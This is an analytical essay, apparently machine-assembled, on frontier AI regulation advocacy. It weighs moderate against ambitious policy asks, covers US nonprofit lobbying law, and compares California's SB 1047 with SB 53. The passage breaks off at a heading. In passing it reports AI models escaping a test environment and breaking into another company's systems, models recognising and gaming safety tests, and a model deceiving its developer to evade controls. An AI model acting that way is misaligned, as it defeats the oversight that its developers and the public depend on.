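# Do Moderate Policy Asks or Large Organisations Do More Good in Advocacy for Frontier AI Regulation?

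## The two choices: how much to ask for, and how large an organisation to build

Frontier AI regulation means legal duties for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These duties are meant to prevent severe harms, such as a model helping someone make biological or chemical weapons, enabling a major cyberattack, or acting outside its developer's control. Lawmakers usually decide which companies to cover by how much computing they use and how much money they make. California's SB 53, the first such law in the United States, applies to developers who have trained a model with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps), with stricter duties for those that also earn more than $500 million a year (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

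New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, and the European Union regulates the same companies under its AI Act. The US federal government has only voluntary arrangements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine regulatory schemes, describes a June 2026 framework under which companies may let officials examine a model before release. In September, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies mostly on voluntary steps such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

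Groups that want binding rules have to decide what to ask for. They and their donors also have to decide whether to put money into a few large organisations or many small ones. These are separate choices, though people often discuss them as a single choice between a big respectable lobby and a small radical campaign.

### The asks, from weakest to strongest

1. A published safety framework obliges the developer to write down which severe risks it checks for and what it will do about them, and to make the document public, often with redactions. CSIS found this duty in all nine schemes.
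2. Incident reporting obliges the developer to tell a public authority when something goes dangerously wrong. New York allows 72 hours; California and the EU set the deadline by how serious the incident is.
3. Whistleblower protection forbids a company to punish employees who report dangers. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that some prominent opponents of SB 1047, a stronger California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, approved of this measure in SB 53.
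4. An outside audit brings in an independent party to check the developer. What the auditor checks can be narrow. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes one statutory audit that asks whether the developer followed its own published procedures, and leaves aside whether its models are safe.
5. Licensing requires a government's permission before a company trains or releases a model. OpenAI itself called for this in 2023.
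6. A power to halt training lets a government order a company to stop building a model.
7. An international moratorium commits many states to stop development beyond some point, usually short of superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at every task), until someone can show that going further is safe.

The ranking follows how much control the developer gives up. Publishing a framework leaves every decision about the model with the company, an audit lets an outsider examine the company's work, and a licensing requirement lets a government refuse permission. The ranking is rough, because a strict reporting duty could burden a company more than whistleblower protection does, and some proposals fall between two steps.

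The AI Kill Switch Act falls between a moderate ask and an ambitious one. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could tell a company to restrict access or disable one capability before telling it to switch the model off, and the company would carry out the order itself. But the bill would cover only systems that are already open to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year, according to the same article. A model still in training would seem to escape it, which makes the bill a good deal weaker than a power to halt training.

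An advocate can ask for more than one policy. Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety advocacy in a report commissioned by the research group Rethink Priorities, points out that many of these policies are independent of each other and could go in the same bill. Other common asks, such as export controls on advanced chips, do not fit on the scale because they apply to chipmakers and cloud providers.

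### What the law lets each kind of organisation do

A 501(c)(3) is a US charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In exchange, it must stay out of election campaigns altogether, and lobbying may form "no substantial part" of its work (Chung, 2025, *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*). By default, the IRS, the US tax authority, judges whether lobbying is substantial from all the circumstances, including the hours volunteers put in.

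A charity can opt for a numerical test instead. It may then spend on lobbying, free of tax, 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15% of the second $500,000, 10% of the third and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million a year. A charity that spends $1 million a year may therefore spend $175,000, or 17.5%, on lobbying. One that spends $17 million reaches the ceiling at just under 6%, and at $50 million the share is 2%. As a charity grows, it can spend a smaller share of its budget on lobbying, so a large organisation that wants to lobby heavily needs a different legal form.

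The legal definition of lobbying is also narrower than the everyday one. Chung says it may exclude nonpartisan research, discussion of broad social issues that doesn't address specific legislation, and testimony that a legislature has requested. A charity can therefore publish a book on the dangers of superintelligence without using up its lobbying allowance. But urging the public to press for a policy can count as lobbying even when no bill exists yet.

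A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, may make lobbying its primary activity, and the IRS allows it to do some election work as long as that stays secondary. Donations to it are not tax-deductible. Several AI groups run both a charity and a 501(c)(4), using the charity for research and public education and the 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

A super PAC works only on elections, so it affects AI law by changing who sits in the legislature. It may take unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions, but nothing from foreign nationals or federal contractors, according to the Federal Election Commission's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. In practice, it buys advertising for or against candidates.

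### Who asks for what

- Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants whistleblower protection, mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities and a voluntary incident database, and it opposes preemption (a federal law's displacement of state laws) until strong federal rules exist, according to ARI's *Our Priorities*.
- Encode, which began as a youth organisation, co-sponsored SB 53 and then lobbied for outside audits in Illinois, a sequence that Encode's *Our values and priorities* recounts.
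- Secure AI Project also co-sponsored SB 53, which a bill analysis from the California Legislature sums up as safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection.
- CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, works on chip export controls, misuse of AI and international cooperation.
- AI Policy Network lobbies Congress for federal guardrails, with loss of control over AI among its concerns.
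- Public First, which Anthropic helped to fund, campaigns for safeguards for the public, with an emphasis on children and workers.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) organised the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and now calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and the public agrees.
- ControlAI briefs lawmakers in the US, Britain, Canada and Germany on the risk of extinction and wants a ban on superintelligence.
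- PauseAI organises protests and letter-writing for an international pause on frontier training.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety groups, argues for an international halt to frontier development.

Both kinds of ask have larger and smaller organisations behind them:

| | Larger organisation | Smaller organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate ask | ARI | Encode |
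| Ambitious ask | Future of Life Institute | PauseAI US |

ARI received a two-year, $3 million grant from Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest funder, and FLI has relied for years on a very large gift from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Encode began as a grassroots group and now leads what Qureshi calls an unlikely coalition of conservatives, bereaved mothers, actors and researchers, but its team is still small. PauseAI US had a single full-time lobbyist in late 2025. All four are small compared with the AI companies, so "large" here means large relative to other advocates.

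The table's rows divide the groups less neatly than its columns do. ARI, AI Policy Network and ControlAI have quite different programmes, but all three endorsed the Kill Switch Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. PauseAI US has run letter-writing campaigns for a federal programme to evaluate AI systems, which is well short of a pause. A group's place in the table reflects what it mainly campaigns for, though it may support other measures when the chance comes.

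### What "doing more good" means

The measure for both choices is how much an extra dollar reduces the risk of catastrophe. It is the probability of catastrophe without the extra spending minus the probability with it, all divided by the amount spent. The measure is counterfactual, so a group gets no credit for a law that would have passed anyway. It is also marginal, so even an organisation with an excellent record may score low if it has little use for more money.

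Nobody can observe the numerator of that fraction, so advocates and donors count bills passed and meetings held instead. These proxies can mislead in several ways. For example, SB 53 had three sponsors: Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Each can truthfully say it helped. But if two of them would have been enough, the third had almost no counterfactual effect on the bill's passage. Adding up the victories on each group's website would also count the same law three times.

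A law can also pass and barely change the risk. A developer that faithfully followed an inadequate plan would pass the audit that METR describes. Advocacy can also do some good without producing a law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it, and a count of laws passed would miss whatever part advocates had in that.

Events also make it hard to tell how much advocacy contributed to a bill's progress. Lieu and his Republican co-sponsor Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Public warnings from current and former Anthropic and OpenAI employees then revived several older bills in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Those bills may have moved because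 of the news, or perhaps because earlier years of advocacy had them ready when it broke, and the record of bills is consistent with both explanations.

Meetings are an even weaker proxy because they measure effort. ControlAI has briefed more than 250 lawmakers, but that number doesn't measure whether the briefings changed any votes.

People who agree on every fact can still judge the same record differently because they disagree about which laws reduce risk. Dickens would ideally like a proposal to show how "this regulation gets passed" would lead to "we survive". By that standard, the state laws so far achieve very little on their own. Someone worried mainly about a terrorist using a chatbot to make a pathogen could reasonably credit them with more.

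### Moderate compared with what?

A moderate ask usually means one close to what lawmakers already accept. By that measure, safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection are moderate in the United States at the end of 2026, while licensing and anything stricter are ambitious. Audits are borderline, since Illinois requires them but legislators in California and New York removed similar requirements from their bills before the bills became law. Democratic senator John Hickenlooper names "robust third-party evaluation requirements" among his priorities for the next Congress in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

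CSIS concludes that the heaviest state proposals failed while "more moderate approaches have become law". If "moderate" only means the kind of bill that passes, this conclusion is true by definition and gives advocates no guidance. It becomes informative when someone ranks the asks by what they require of developers before knowing which will succeed.

Dickens objects instead to the idea that a moratorium on frontier development is an extreme position. He thinks it would do the most to prevent extinction. He argues that if a technology might kill everyone and nobody knows how to prevent that, banning it is a mild response, since governments already ban far less dangerous things. He finds it strange to hold the view he attributes to AI companies, that the technology has a more than one in ten chance of killing everyone and that they should build it anyway.

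He and CSIS are measuring from different starting points. One is what lawmakers accept, which changes quickly. CSIS, whose analysis ran to June 2026, reported that shutdown requirements had lost traction and were absent from the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. Lieu and Moran introduced theirs in July. By mid-September, senators were negotiating over a draft that included a power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that bipartisan talks had stalled. After Democrats won both chambers in November, the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, saw bipartisan support emerging for ideas ranging from kill switches to bans on superintelligence.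 However, introducing a bill takes little effort, and President Trump, whose signature any law would normally need, has called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax.

Public opinion is another starting point, and it may be well ahead of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. This is strong evidence that voters care, but we can learn little from it about which rules they would find moderate, because the question combined AI with data centres, which people can oppose over their electricity bills without having any view on superintelligence.

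Dickens judges a policy ask against the size of the risk, which people dispute. AP reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. To someone who accepts a figure near that, a duty to publish a safety plan looks too weak and a ban looks proportionate, while someone who puts the chance at one in a million may find even a yearly audit excessive.

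## How a policy ask trades its chance of passing against its effect

Advocates who agree on the size of the risk still have to choose between a weak law that might pass and a strong one that probably won't. One way to compare the two is to estimate how far each campaign would lower the probability of catastrophe:

*Value of a campaign = (change in the chance of passing × risk the law removes) + effect on later policy − what the same effort would have done otherwise*

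The change in the chance of passing includes only what the campaign causes. A campaign can also help or harm later policy, even if its bill fails. The opportunity cost is subtracted because a lobbyist who spends March on one bill can't spend that time on another.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a year of advocacy would raise a modest bill's chance of passing from 30% to 35%, and the bill would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.9%. The same year spent on a strong bill would raise its chance of passing from 0.1% to 0.2%, and that bill would cut the risk by 5 points.

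- Modest bill: 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 percentage points
- Strong bill: 0.001 × 5 = 0.005 percentage points

Each campaign lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 20,000, so if neither affects later policy, the group has no reason to prefer one over the other.

If an advocate multiplied each bill's effect by its total chance of passing, instead of by the campaign's increase in that chance, the modest bill would score 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035 and the strong one 0.002 × 5 = 0.01. The modest bill would look three and a half times better, but only because this method credits the campaign with the 30 percentage points that the bill had before anyone lobbied for it. People make much the same error when they dismiss a strong ask because it "can't pass", since they consider its chance of passing but not how much a campaign would change that chance.

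A campaign for a bill that is already 98% likely to pass can raise that chance by at most 2 percentage points, so the campaign is worth little however good the bill is. If a bill is very unlikely to pass, a campaign may not raise its chance at all, and then the bill's potential effect doesn't matter either.

### The break-even ratio

The strong bill in the example removes fifty times as much risk as the modest one. The modest campaign therefore breaks even if it raises its bill's chance by fifty times as much as the same effort would raise the strong bill's. It does exactly that, with 5 points against 0.1. Changing one input at a time upsets the balance:

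| Change to the example | Ratio needed | Ratio achieved | Better campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | Equal |
| Advocacy lifts the modest bill by 1 point, not 5 | 50 | 10 | Strong, by 5 times |
| The modest bill removes 0.02 points of risk, not 0.1 | 250 | 50 | Strong, by 5 times |
| Advocacy lifts the strong bill by 0.01 points, not 0.1 | 50 | 500 | Modest, by 10 times |
| The strong bill removes 20 points of risk, not 5 | 200 | 50 | Strong, by 4 times |

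The lift to the strong bill's chance of passing is probably the hardest of these inputs to estimate. An experienced lobbyist might be able to tell a 30% bill from a 50% one, but nobody has a method for telling a lift of 0.1 points from a lift of 0.01, and that error alone changes the answer tenfold. Such estimates also change quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt his plan for delaying superintelligence when he discussed it with Lawfare. Much may also depend on who has to agree. According to *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, domestic regulation offers more hope than international restraint, though not a great deal.

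A modest law's effect on later policy can matter as much as the law itself. Suppose that, once in force, it raises the chance of the strong law by 2 percentage points. This adds 0.05 × 0.02 × 5 = 0.005 points to the campaign's value, doubling it. If the modest law instead lowers that chance by 2 percentage points, the campaign is worth nothing. Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, looked for research on the direction of this effect and found the results inconclusive.

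### The shape of the benefit

Much of the disagreement between moderate and ambitious advocates is about how risk falls as rules accumulate. Imagine ten rules that together would remove 10 points of risk. On the steady view, each rule removes about one point, so winning three removes about 3. On the threshold view, the first nine remove nothing and the tenth removes all 10. Modest asks do well on the steady view but have almost no direct value on the threshold view, where they matter only if they make the last rule easier to win.

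MIRI holds the threshold view. Its *Summary* (2026) describes four ways governments could respond to advanced AI: leave most decisions to the companies, race to build superintelligence as a US national project, deter one another by threatening sabotage, or build an "off switch" and probably use it to halt frontier development. MIRI considers only the last acceptable. It argues that developers will soon build systems that exceed the best humans at every task, that nobody knows how to steer such systems, and that the likely result is human extinction whoever builds them. On this view, a law that leaves even one developer free to go ahead leaves most of the danger in place. MIRI therefore wants a lasting, global and enforceable moratorium, and says light-touch regulation does nothing about loss of control. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial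 Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI's governance team, would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some AI research.

Dickens is less absolute, and thinks weak rules can reduce the risk slightly. He gives mandatory safety tests a small chance of catching something catastrophic, but expects an AI clever enough to kill everyone to be able to fool its tests. He adds that a law that also required any model that failed to be shut down would be much stronger than anything legislators have passed.

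The best reply to the threshold view is that it fits some dangers better than others. The same draft treaty paper says humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that don't involve AI taking over. Partial measures can still help with those. A rule that stops one terrorist in three from getting help with a pathogen prevents deaths. A commenter on *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's longer report on the four responses, complained that groups trying to influence policy conflate catastrophes people could recover from with ones they couldn't. This may explain some of the disagreement over modest laws, with one side counting only extinctions and the other counting disasters of every size.

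Nobody knows exactly where a threshold would lie, either. If it were equally likely to be at any of the ten rules, each rule would have a one-in-ten chance of being the decisive one, and the expected benefit would rise by the same amount with each rule, as it does on the steady view. MIRI would presumably answer that there isn't much doubt about where the threshold is, because only a halt stops people from building an AI that kills everyone. If that's right, the early rules have almost no chance of being decisive, and the expected benefit stays flat until near the last rule.

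Miles Brundage, in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, expects partial measures to achieve much more. Brundage, who leads AVERI, an organisation that promotes audits of AI companies, thinks governments have started too late to handle AI well. He wants them to aim for 80% of the risk reduction with 20% of the effort that a slower, better-prepared world would have made. He argues that safeguards needn't be perfect because most people don't want to kill everyone, and that AI companies have a selfish interest in avoiding disaster. He also thinks AI safety is less difficult than some people claim and expects AI to help with safety research and defence. If he is right, the first efforts bring most of the benefit, which favours early, limited measures even more than if the benefit rose in proportion to effort. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* contains a similar case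 for four kinds of work, including standards and monitoring, each of which could improve the odds without the others.

Brundage's argument is weak because it depends on the 20% of effort going into the right rules. Legislatures don't rank rules by how much risk they remove, and the rules that companies resist least may well do the least. Brundage says industry lobbying left both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with fatal flaws. Under both laws, a company's published safety policy can be bad, and nobody outside the company has to check that the company follows it. He wants new state laws that build on these two, a federal compromise, and rigorous audits of the leading companies on a few of the largest risks. He is asking for more than whatever can pass this year, and he admits that the 80% may be out of reach.

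In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allowed ten years of safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody made an effort. Between these are plans in which the US government secures one to three years, or a leading company spends a lead of two to nine months on safety. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how someone can take takeover seriously without believing that only a global halt helps. They give little support to today's modest laws, though, because risk falls in his scheme when developers get more time and put more work into safety, and a duty to publish a framework guarantees neither.

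An advocate who can't decide between the two views can average them. Giving the threshold view a 50% chance halves the modest bill's expected benefit in the example, from 0.1 points to 0.05, and doubles the ratio it needs, from 50 to 100. This twofold change is smaller than the tenfold error in guessing how far advocacy moves a strong bill. An advocate would have to be nearly certain of the threshold to reject modest bills on these grounds alone.

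Pessimism can favour strong asks even without a threshold. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* reprints a passage in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, places humanity at the bottom of a "logistic success curve", where doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". A logistic curve is S-shaped, so the same amount of progress changes the probability very little at either end and a lot in the middle.

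Suppose two advocates agree that a modest law would halve the odds of catastrophe and a strong law would divide them by 100. The first advocate starts from a 20% risk. The modest law would cut that to 11.1% and the strong law to 0.2%, so the strong law would remove only about twice as much risk. The second starts from a 99% risk. The modest law would cut that by 1 percentage point and the strong law by 49, so a campaign for the modest law would have to raise its bill's chance of passing by fifty times as much to reduce risk equally. The two advocates should therefore campaign for different laws, even though they agree about what each law would do to the odds.

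### Dickens's review of weak regulations

Most of the paths that Dickens finds from weak rules to lower risk pass through somebody else's later decision.

Controls on chip exports are an exception, because they act directly on how fast other countries can develop AI. Slower progress abroad would leave more time for safety research, and having fewer serious competitors would make a pause easier to arrange. Dickens calls export controls the closest thing to a free win, since both safety advocates and people who want faster AI progress like them, and chipmakers are the only powerful interest group that objects. He concedes that US companies feel most of their competitive pressure from each other, which the controls don't affect. He briefly dismisses the worry that other countries will respond by building their own chip industries, arguing that making something harder doesn't make it easier.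 This seems too quick, because a country could fall behind for five years and end up with a supply chain that nobody else controls.

One reader replied that the main drawback of export controls is that they damage the prospects for international cooperation on AI. This objection is awkward for anyone who wants a global ban, because a ban needs China's agreement. Controls that reduce the risk a little now could raise it later by making that agreement harder to get.

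Evaluations, or tests for dangerous capabilities, give officials and the public better information about what models can do. A later law could also require a model to be shut down if its results crossed some threshold. Dickens thinks many people in AI safety overrate evaluations, though he still counts them among the better light-touch options. Finding a danger doesn't make a model safe, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and a test gives companies a target to optimise for. Another reader suggested comparing several independent sources, such as attempts to provoke bad behaviour, records of how the model acts in real use, and a second team's attempt to reproduce the findings, because a model would find it harder to fool them all at once. That would address the worry about gaming, but it wouldn't help fix a model that failed.

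A duty to publish a safety framework could make companies slightly safer by forcing them to have one, and it lets outsiders press for improvements. Dickens considers this a minor win because most frontier companies already publish frameworks, which he thinks are hopelessly inadequate against extinction and expects companies to drop when they become inconvenient. If the law also obliges companies to follow what they publish, they may respond by promising less. Brundage is much more hopeful about partial measures but has nearly the same complaint, that a company could satisfy the RAISE Act's demand for a detailed policy with "detailed garbage". Their agreement despite such different views should probably worry the rule's supporters.

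Dickens also calls whistleblower protection a free win, though one with a small effect on extinction risk. It makes employees more willing to expose dangerous conduct, which may create political will for stronger rules. The employee warnings that helped revive several bills in September fit this pattern fairly well. But nobody has shown that legal protection led the employees to speak, and some of them had already left their jobs.

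Incident reports work similarly, by letting officials learn about frightening events. Dickens finds them less promising than evaluations because incidents may not happen, may go undetected, or may come too late. The Hugging Face break-in and the Kill Switch Act that followed it, a month after he published, suggest that incidents do happen and that lawmakers respond to them. But a reporting law makes a difference only when the company would otherwise have kept quiet.

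Security requirements are meant to stop rivals and criminals from stealing a model. If competitors can't copy the leader's model, they put less pressure on the leader, which can then slow down more easily. Rogue groups also can't misuse a model they don't have. Dickens thinks such rules would be very good if they worked. But he doubts whether they belong in a list of weak regulations, because effective ones would have to be highly restrictive, and even the best current security can't keep out sophisticated thieves.

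If these paths are right, a modest law on evaluations, whistleblowers or incidents is worth much more when someone is ready to use what it reveals. The same report of a dangerous model could lead to a shutdown law in one Congress and a single hearing in another. The modest law's value depends partly on the groups asking for stronger rules, so it is odd to treat campaigns for modest laws and campaigns for stronger ones purely as rivals.

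A weak law can also do harm. Dickens mentions that people may tire of regulation once some is in place, and that slower AI progress delays real benefits, although he thinks the reduction in risk easily justifies the delay. He gives little weight to the companies' claim that regulation would interfere with their own, more sensible safeguards. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* takes this claim further, arguing that regulations will almost certainly target the wrong things and so draw safety staff away from useful work. If the modest bill in the example raised risk by 0.1 points instead of lowering it, a successful campaign would do as much harm as it was supposed to do good. A duty to publish documents seems unlikely to do that much damage, but the argument is stronger against detailed technical rules that companies must follow whether or not they help.

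### Endorsing a bill and working on it

Dickens would rather put additional effort into strong regulations, but he is still glad when people campaign for weak ones, and happier when those regulations become law. These positions are compatible because supporting a bill can take very different amounts of work.

A group that mainly wants a ban on superintelligence can endorse SB 53 in an afternoon. SB 53 wasn't competing with a stronger bill for the same votes, so endorsing it didn't displace one. Suppose a year of the group's work on the strong bill is worth 0.005 points, as in the example. One working day out of 250 is then worth 0.00002 points. A day spent endorsing the modest bill does as much good if it raises that bill's chance of passing by 0.02 percentage points. A whole year spent on the modest bill would need to raise its chance by 5 percentage points.

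Dickens adds that a group that wants a global halt may confuse some people if it also backs transparency rules, though he expects most people to understand.

The case against actively opposing a modest bill is stronger still. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, the law professor Salib (2025) responded to legal scholars who accepted that AI could cause mass casualties but opposed the RAISE Act and California's SB 1047 as badly drafted or better left to Congress. He argued that rejecting a bill makes sense only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to think it will be on offer. These scholars wanted neater laws rather than stronger ones, but the test applies equally to an advocate holding out for a ban, who needs some reason to believe that the modest law's failure would bring the ban closer.

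For people who work on policy full-time, the answer depends on who is doing the work. A lobbyist with ten years of contacts among state legislators may be able to do a lot for a modest bill and nothing for an international treaty. The reverse could be true of a physicist with contacts in Beijing. Dickens accepts this and says that people who work in policy should probably choose based more on their situation than on which laws are better in the abstract. He also calls the arguments for his own preference "far from definitive". Donors have less reason to choose based on their circumstances, because their money can go to either kind of group.

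### How short timelines affect the choice

Many of the people in this debate think very powerful AI is only a few years away. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's timelines shortened slightly in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by November it was saying that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, looked likely in 2027. These are one group's forecasts, and the April revision alone moved the date by more than a year in three months.

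Advocates draw opposite conclusions from dates like these. Dickens wants to push for strong rules now, since there may not be time to pass a weak law, learn from it and ask for more. Salib used them to defend the modest bill already under consideration, writing that four years is an eternity in AI and that Congress wasn't about to offer anything better. Brundage thinks the delay has already done a lot of damage. If governments had created demand for safety audits in 2025, there might have been enough auditors by late 2026 to examine hundreds of companies. He now wants to focus on the top few dozen at most.

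We can account for this in the formula by multiplying each benefit by the chance that it arrives in time. Suppose, again for illustration, that a modest law has an 80% chance of taking effect before the danger arrives, and a strong law, which needs new institutions, has a 20% chance. The modest bill's direct value falls from 0.005 points to 0.004, and the strong bill's falls from 0.005 to 0.001, so on the steady view short timelines favour the modest bill. On the threshold view, the modest bill has no direct value, and its value as a step towards a stronger law shrinks at least as much as the strong bill's value, because the stronger law has to come after it. Short timelines therefore lower the expected benefit of both campaigns on this view, but give no reason to switch to modest bills.

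MIRI's fallback proposal has the same difficulty. If a halt isn't politically possible yet, MIRI proposes starting with an "off switch", the monitoring, legal powers and institutions governments would need to stop AI development. Countries could agree to build this without agreeing that a halt is necessary. But MIRI says building it could take years, so on the shortest AI timelines it might not be ready in time.

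The trade-off changes when a policy delays the danger itself, because a law that gained even one year would give every slower measure a better chance of taking effect in time. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development, to allow time to solve the technical problems. AI Futures Project has also looked for small ways to begin. In November it proposed that companies make verified disclosures of how they divide up their computing power, and called this "a promising first step toward pacing the frontier". In June, Dickens had been puzzled by a related idea, that companies should tell the government in advance about large training runs. He could see that a government needs this information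 before it can restrict training, but not what disclosure would achieve on its own.

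## What was gained and lost when frontier AI bills were weakened

California and New York come closest to a real test of strong bills against weak ones. In both states the legislature passed a strong bill, the governor wouldn't accept it, and a weaker version by the same author became law. Illinois then copied most of the weaker text and added outside audits, which legislators in the other two states had dropped. The texts show exactly what advocates gave up to get a signature, but it is harder to tell whether those concessions were necessary.

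### What California gave up

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both California bills, SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025). Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both, with CAIS Action Fund on SB 1047 and Secure AI Project on SB 53. The table compares the version of SB 1047 that reached the governor, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with the final text of SB 53, from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

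| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down promptly | No requirement |
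| Duty of care | Reasonable care, and no release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer must follow its own published framework |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents |
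| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The duty of care was probably the biggest loss. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care that their models didn't pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and forbade them to release a model that still posed one. If the state sued, the court could consider whether the developer's precautions were worse than its competitors'.

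SB 53 sets no such standard. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" catastrophic risk, and follow it. A company that sets a very high bar for calling a model dangerous can comply without making anything safer. It can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The words "due care" appear only in the legislature's opening findings, which are not legally binding.

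People harmed by a careless developer can still sue under ordinary negligence law. But SB 1047 would have let the state attorney general sue over an imminent threat to public safety, before anyone was hurt.

The shutdown clause was weaker than its reputation suggested. It would have required a developer to be able to stop training and turn off the copies of its model that it controlled, and to write down in advance when it would do so. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed the same ability for customers training such models. The clause would not have given the government the power to halt training itself, which ambitious advocates ask for, though a court could have issued an injunction.

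The change to incident reports looks like a matter of deadlines, but the definition of an incident matters more. SB 1047 covered any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm through, for example, a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a serious failure of the developer's controls. SB 53 covers four narrower cases:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury;
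- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 would seem to fit SB 1047's definition easily. Under SB 53, however, if nobody was hurt and the damage was far below a billion dollars, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models had deceived the company to get around its controls. SB 53's reporting rule, which is meant to warn officials about near misses, may therefore not cover one of the most alarming so far.

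SB 53 also has narrower whistleblower protection than SB 1047. SB 1047 would have protected an engineer outside the safety team who reported a danger that broke no law, but SB 53 doesn't. SB 53's protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

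Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have owed up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. However, SB 1047's large fines would have applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat. The attorney general can seek fines under SB 53 when a large developer fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its framework, even if no harm results. SB 53 may therefore be easier to enforce, though a company earning over $500 million a year can afford to pay $1 million.

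SB 53 improved on SB 1047 in a few ways. It requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The second requirement matters to people worried about loss of control, since a company might use a dangerous model in its own research long before selling it. SB 53 also lists a model "evading the control" of its developer among the catastrophic risks, which SB 1047 didn't do explicitly.

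Coverage widened in some ways and narrowed in others. SB 53 has no minimum training cost, so a developer that trains a large model cheaply still has some duties. But SB 53 wouldn't require a start-up that hasn't earned anything yet to publish a framework, even if it had spent a billion dollars of investors' money on a model. SB 1047 would have imposed its duties before training began.

Legislators had already narrowed SB 1047 before it reached the governor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) describes the March version, which would have created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models. By August, this entity had become a nine-member board that could approve regulations, such as updates to the computing threshold. SB 53 has no board, and an agency can only recommend new thresholds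 to the legislature.

### Why Newsom vetoed one and signed the other

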